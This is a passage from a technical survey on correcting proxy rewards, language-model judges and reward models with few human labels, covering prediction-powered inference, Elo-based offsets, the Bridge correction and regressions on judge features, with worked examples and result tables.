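ignoring logarithms. Here κ is large when some comparisons are nearly certain, and C₁, which is at least 1, sets how readily the method uses the reference policy instead of the most informative pair of policies. The d features are those of the true reward, so one wrong weight in the proxy gives the same bound as d wrong weights. Up to constants, it is also the bound for learning from scratch.

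A separate theorem covers the version used in the main experiments, which sets C₁ to zero. It guarantees that the final policy is at least as good as the reference policy if the comparisons are noiseless and follow a particular model of preferences, and the policy has stopped changing. It doesn't give the number of comparisons needed to get there.

They do prove a large saving in one constructed example. An agent chooses once among n actions. The proxy ranks action 1 first and action n second, while the true reward ranks action n first and action 2 second. The reference policy always picks action 2. The method compares action 1 with action 2, learns that action 2 is better and lowers the reward for action 1. Action n then ranks first, which is correct, so one comparison is enough. A learner that compares random pairs needs n/2 comparisons on average before action 1 comes up, or 500 for a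 thousand actions.

Both learners in this example keep the proxy and correct it in the same way, so the factor of 500 comes entirely from choosing a better comparison. It is not evidence that learning a correction takes fewer labels than learning the full reward.

A second example shows how the method can get stuck. After the first repair, the new policy does better than the reference policy but isn't optimal. The expert and the proxy both rank the new policy's run higher, so the loss discourages any further change. The method never finds the better action because neither policy ever takes it.

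### Fewer labels, but more information in each

Ni, Lu and Cai (*CoRe*, 2026) report a larger reduction in labels. They sum two rewards, each limited to between −0.5 and 0.5. A language model writes the first as code and revises it to agree with a set of preferences. A neural network learns the second from images. On seven Meta-World tasks, the combination averaged a 99% success rate with 500 labels per task. Three other methods did much worse with between 4,900 and 21,000 labels.

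A vision-language model (which takes both images and text) provided the labels instead of people, and each method used a different kind of label. Ni and colleagues had the model compare short videos and judge how important each frame was, whereas one competitor had it compare single images and another had it rate them. Ni and colleagues' 500 labels involved 4,000 images, compared with 4,900 for the competitor that used the fewest, so most of the tenfold advantage over that competitor disappears when images are counted instead of labels.

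Their tests of the separate parts are more informative. Averaged over the seven tasks, success was 83% with the code alone and 59% with the learned reward alone, so each part added something. But in the loss they give, the learned reward is fitted to the preferences without the code's score as an offset. It is therefore a second estimate of the full reward rather than a residual, and the gain from combining them doesn't show that the code's error was simple.

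### The missing experiment

None of these experiments varies the complexity of the proxy's error while keeping the error's size and the policy's exploration fixed. A simulation could do this without human labels. Suppose the true reward depends on 1,000 uncorrelated features and has a variance of 1. Three proxies could each have an error with a variance of 0.2, with wrong weights on 10 features in the first, 100 in the second and all 1,000 in the third.

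Every learner trains on the same stored comparisons, so differences in exploration can't affect the result. One learner fits the full reward and another fits a sparse correction to each proxy. If complexity determines the number of labels, the rates from Yao and colleagues predict about 46, 230 and 1,000 units of labels for the three corrections, and 1,000 for the full reward. If only the size of the error matters, all three corrections should have the same learning curve. Adding a learner that receives the proxy's internal features would test the second position in the same experiment.

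A further test would measure the effect of exploration. The experimenter saves all the comparisons from a run with a corrected proxy, uses them to fit a full reward from scratch, and trains a new policy on that reward. If the new policy does as well as the original, the proxy helped mainly by producing useful comparisons. If it does much worse, the proxy also made the reward easier to learn.

Two baselines used by Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues come close to this design. Both compare the current policy with the reference policy and keep the two policies similar, but one learns the full reward and the other learns a correction. However, each baseline trains its own policy, so the two learn from different runs. Exchanging their stored comparisons would remove that difference.

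## Correcting language-model judges and reward models with few human labels

Developers now often use a language model as the proxy, either as a judge, which reads an answer and grades it, usually with a written explanation, or as a reward model, which is trained to output a score, often using cheap preference data. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, identified 12 kinds of bias in judges. Researchers have tried corrections that range from a single number to a retrained network, and the smallest ones account for a surprisingly large share of the improvement.

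### Correcting an average

Suppose the help desk has a judge accept or reject a million answers, and wants to know what share an expert would accept. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the judge's average over all n answers and adds its average error on m answers that an expert has also labelled:

$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i)+\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}\big(r(x_j)-p(x_j)\big)$$

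*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that this estimate is right on average for any n and m, if the two sets of answers are independent samples. Its variance is

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{n}+\frac{\mathrm{Var}(g)}{m}$$

With a million judge verdicts, the first term is negligible, so the number of expert labels needed depends only on the variance of the residual. The residual's complexity doesn't matter, because the developer is estimating one number, the mean of g, which is the same regardless of which answers have which errors. Suppose a judge scores half the answers 1 point too high and half 1 point too low. With 100 labels, the standard error of its estimated average error is 0.1, whether the judge overrates long answers and underrates short ones or its errors are random. A correction using only answer length could fix every score in the first case, but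 no correction could fix any of them in the second.

Suppose the expert would accept 60% of the answers, and the judge accepts 90% of those and 30% of the rest. The judge then accepts 66% overall and disagrees with the expert on 18%. For a standard error of 2 percentage points, the help desk needs 600 labels without the judge and 441 with it. PPI++, a later version that also adjusts how much the judge's verdicts count, needs 369. Even then, this judge saves less than 40% of the labels, although it agrees with the expert on 82% of the answers.

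*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, by Lee, Zeng and colleagues, instead corrects the judge's acceptance rate using its two error rates. In the example, this gives (0.66 − 0.30)/(0.90 − 0.30) = 0.60, the right answer. But estimating both error rates from a random sample takes about 960 labels for the same standard error, more than would be needed without the judge. The method's advantage is that the share of good answers can differ between the labelled answers and the million.

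PPI++ saves more human labels when the judge's scores correlate more strongly with human scores. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) requires a correlation of at least 0.80 on answer accuracy for a judge to pass the first of its two tests. At 0.80, PPI++ needs 36% as many human labels as using human scores alone. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.275 for a judge based on LLaMA-3-8B, and at that level PPI++ needs 92% as many.

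That judge also scored answers 23 points too high on average. Subtracting 23 from every score would correct the average but leave the correlation at 0.275. The help desk's original rule is 0.5 points too high on average over the four answers in the first example. Subtracting 0.5 corrects the average, but the false promise still scores higher than the blunt correct line, 4.5 to 1.5. Prediction-powered inference is therefore useful for reporting how good a chatbot is, but it can't improve a reward for choosing answers or training a policy.

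Most versions also assume that the developer picks the answers to label without looking at earlier labels. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) extends the method to rankings where earlier preferences determine which models to compare next.

### One number for each source

A correction can start to change rankings once it has a separate number for each source of answers. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *CHARM*, found that reward models give unduly high scores to answers from certain language models. They correct this with Elo ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. A model's rating implies how often it should win:

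$$P(\text{A beats B})=\frac{1}{1+10^{(\text{Elo}_B-\text{Elo}_A)/400}}$$

A lead of 100 points, for instance, corresponds to a 64% win rate for A. The method adds one offset Δ to all the overrated model's scores so that the model's average predicted win rate matches the rate from the ratings. If the reward model gave the overrated model a lead of 2 on every question (a win rate of 88%) and the win rate from the ratings were 50%, Δ would be −2.

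The offset can't change the order of two answers from the same source, and it requires knowing where an answer came from. Zhu, Tan and colleagues therefore use the adjusted scores to relabel pairs of answers to 20,000 prompts, and train the reward model further on the result. These are the accuracies of one reward model, Skywork, on RM-Bench, a test where it has to pick the better of two answers:

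| Version | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.7 | 62.0 | 52.8 | 95.9 | 69.9 |
| Trained further without the offset | 68.9 | 61.9 | 53.1 | 95.9 | 70.0 |
| Trained further with the offset | 73.9 | 62.4 | 53.9 | 95.8 | 71.5 |

The second row shows that the gain comes from the offset, not the extra training. Across five reward models, the average gain over the originals was 0.74 points, but the model whose scores were already closest to the ratings got slightly worse. In a separate run, using a different offset for each of six question types raised Skywork's average to 72.3, compared with 71.4 for a single offset.

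The method uses no new human labels, but the ratings it uses summarise a very large number of human votes. A developer without such ratings could estimate one win rate from 100 comparisons, with a standard error of at most 5 percentage points. Zhu, Tan and colleagues didn't test whether a reward model trained directly on those comparisons would improve as much.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) weights each judge in a panel by approximately log(a/(1 − a)), where a is the judge's accuracy. A judge that picks the better answer 30% of the time gets a weight of −0.85, so the method reverses its votes and gives them as much weight as those of a judge that is right 70% of the time. This is the same case as the reversed proxy described earlier, and one number again corrects it.

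In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) tested whether more complicated ways of combining judges justify the labels they need. They compared simple methods, such as a weighted sum, with a table that has a separate entry for every pattern of verdicts. With seven judges that answer only yes or no, the table already has 128 entries. The simple methods had the lower error in 16 of 20 pairings of dataset and label budget, though the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in only 11. When the researchers constructed labels that depended jointly on six judges' verdicts, the table had the lower error, and its squared error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 as the number of labels increased.

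With very few human comparisons, it may be impossible to produce a ranking without a judge panel. *DIAL* (2026) reports that a ranking model fitted to a small number of human comparisons often had no finite solution. This happens, for example, when one item wins or loses every comparison, as in the earlier boosting example. Methods that combined those comparisons with verdicts from 21 judges still worked well.

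### A few weights

Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, correct individual scores with a method called Bridge. They assume that a judge's score is a rescaled human score plus a weighted sum of features x, such as length or the amount of bold text. Solving for the human score gives

$$r(x)=\frac{p(x)-\gamma^\top x}{\beta}$$

where β is the scale and γ holds the weights. A set of cutoffs then turns r into a probability for each possible rating. To get p, they work backwards from the probabilities that the judge gives each rating, so the method needs no access to the judge's weights.

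In their main test, they set γ to zero, which leaves the correction with five parameters for ratings from 1 to 5 (one scale and four cutoffs) and three for comparisons that allow ties. They fitted it to between 20 and 320 human labels for each of six judges, using rated answers from BigGen Bench and comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Averaged over the judges, the correction consistently improved on the judges' raw verdicts in accuracy, calibration and log loss. It also matched or beat ordinary logistic regression on the same probabilities. Showing one of the judges up to 80 of the labelled examples in its prompt helped only slightly.

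They then added features, merging closely correlated ones to reduce an initial 47 to 31 for BigGen Bench and 37 for Chatbot Arena. After they corrected for multiple testing, only three features on Chatbot Arena had a significant weight for any judge. All six judges undervalued length and creativity and overvalued bold text relative to people. On BigGen Bench, 11 features were significant for at least one judge.

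These results are consistent with a sparse error, but a significance test can also miss a small effect when there are too few labels. With a random tenth of the Arena data (about 500 comparisons), the tests detected only 8% of the effects they detected with the full data, and with half the data they detected 46%. More labels would probably reveal more features. Adding features improved the predictions somewhat, but Maia Polo and colleagues report that the largest gains came without them. A developer with 100 labels should therefore fit the scale and cutoffs first.

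### Thousands of weights

*Quantitative LLM Judges* (Sahoo, Karnuthala and colleagues, 2025) tests a correction that leaves the judge frozen. The judge writes an explanation, which its final layer turns into 4,096 numbers. A linear regression then predicts the human score from those numbers and the judge's own score. The paper compares this correction with fine-tuning the judge on the same labels.

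Two of Sahoo and colleagues' four datasets have human ratings. One contains ratings of summaries, with 859 labels used for training, and the other is HelpSteer2, with 2,030. The judges were Prometheus, a model built for grading, and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives mean squared errors. Sahoo and colleagues measured the errors in the first, fourth and fifth columns of figures. The second and third columns are estimated upper limits, explained below.

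| Dataset and judge | Judge alone | Guessing the average | Judge, shifted and scaled | Regression | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Prometheus | 6.35 | 2.84 | 2.56 | 2.63 | 3.62 |
| Summaries, Llama | 4.70 | 2.84 | 2.63 | 2.70 | 3.07 |
| HelpSteer2, Prometheus | 2.23 | 1.49 | 1.43 | 1.43 | 2.13 |
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 2.19 | 1.49 | 1.42 | 1.37 | 2.16 |

The estimates use the earlier result that a prediction with correlation ρ leaves at least 1 − ρ² of the variance of the human scores, whatever its scale. Each reported error and correlation therefore sets an upper limit on the variance, which is also the error of always guessing the average. Multiplying the lowest limit by (1 − ρ²) for a judge gives a limit on its error after the best shift and scale. (The correlations are averages over ten runs, so these limits are approximate.)

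The regression on the judge's internal features, which had 4,097 weights, cut Prometheus's error on summaries from 6.35 to 2.63. Guessing the average would have achieved most of this reduction, and a two-parameter fit to the judge's score would have done at least about as well as the regression. The internal features clearly helped only for Llama on HelpSteer2.

Fine-tuning looks poor in the table because the fine-tuned judges' scores were still badly scaled. Fine-tuning Prometheus gave a higher correlation, which ignores scale, than the regression did on both datasets (0.37 against 0.32, and 0.34 against 0.30). Shifting and scaling the fine-tuned scores would have cut their errors to about 2.45 and 1.32, the lowest on each dataset. With Llama, fine-tuning and the regression tied on summaries at 0.23, and the regression did better on HelpSteer2. For a developer who wants to rank answers,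 these results don't favour keeping the proxy frozen, even with only hundreds or a few thousand labels.

Sahoo and colleagues also varied the number of labels. With 86 labels for summaries and 203 for HelpSteer2, their best regressions still had a lower squared error than the judges alone. The linear regression also had a lower squared error than fine-tuning in every comparison except on summaries with all 8,590 labels. The 2025 abstract states that the approach can need fewer labels than fine-tuning. The abstract of the 2026 version, *Quantitative LLM Judges Using Post-Hoc Score Calibration*, claims only that the approach is "competitive with" a fine-tuning method called TRACT.

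The next step up would be to train a whole network to learn the residual of a frozen reward model, as Cao and colleagues did for robots. No published experiment appears to have done this for language and compared the result with both fine-tuning and training from scratch on the same number of human labels. It is therefore unclear whether a network can learn a reward model's residual more easily than the reward itself.

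### Errors of style and errors of substance

Length, formatting and tone are easy to measure, so a few weights can correct a judge's errors about them. Human labels are still needed to tell whether the judge overrates or underrates each one. A common fix is to penalise long answers, on the assumption that judges overrate them. Maia Polo and colleagues found judges that underrate long answers relative to people, including GPT-4 Turbo, the main judge on a leaderboard that uses this fix. For these judges, a length penalty could reduce agreement with people.

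If developers know which model wrote each answer, they can also correct a judge's preference for its own answers, or those of related models, with one number per model. Otherwise the correction has to rely on features typical of each model's answers. In the pairs that Zhu, Tan and colleagues built, Skywork originally preferred 357 answers with emojis and rejected 150. After the offset, it preferred 193 and rejected 313. The offset may have overcorrected here, because it penalises everything typical of the overrated model, including features that people like.

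Factual mistakes are much harder to correct. The offset raised Skywork's accuracy by 5.2 points on chat, but by only 0.4 on maths and 1.1 on code. Its accuracy on code was still 53.9%, when guessing would get 50%. The remaining error there is in judging whether the answer is correct, as in the earlier example of a proxy that measures fluency and ignores correctness.

Using a language model to compute the missing feature may not help. Maia Polo and colleagues included a factuality rating among their original features, but the model that produced it was given only the answer, with no reference to check it against. If the help desk's judge and the model computing the feature both lack the refund policy, they will probably miss the same false promise. As in the earlier example of the customer's contract, the judge then needs a new input rather than more expert labels.

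A judge's explanation sometimes contains information that its score misses. Sahoo and colleagues tested Llama as a judge on OffsetBias, a set of synthetic pairs in which one answer is good and the other is fluent but has a serious flaw, such as an error or a drift off topic. Llama's scores picked the good answer 62% of the time. A regression on the difference between its explanations for the two answers, trained on 680 pairs, reached 80%, compared with 72% for fine-tuning.

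In a separate test, randomly dropping seven eighths of the regression's features reduced its accuracy from 84% to 59%. This suggests that a handful of weights would not have been enough, and it supports reusing the judge's internal structure. But the flaws in OffsetBias are artificial, so the regression may have learned how that dataset's flawed answers are typically written rather than how to spot a mistake. A better test would train the regression on OffsetBias pairs and then measure its accuracy on mistakes that experts found in ordinary answers.
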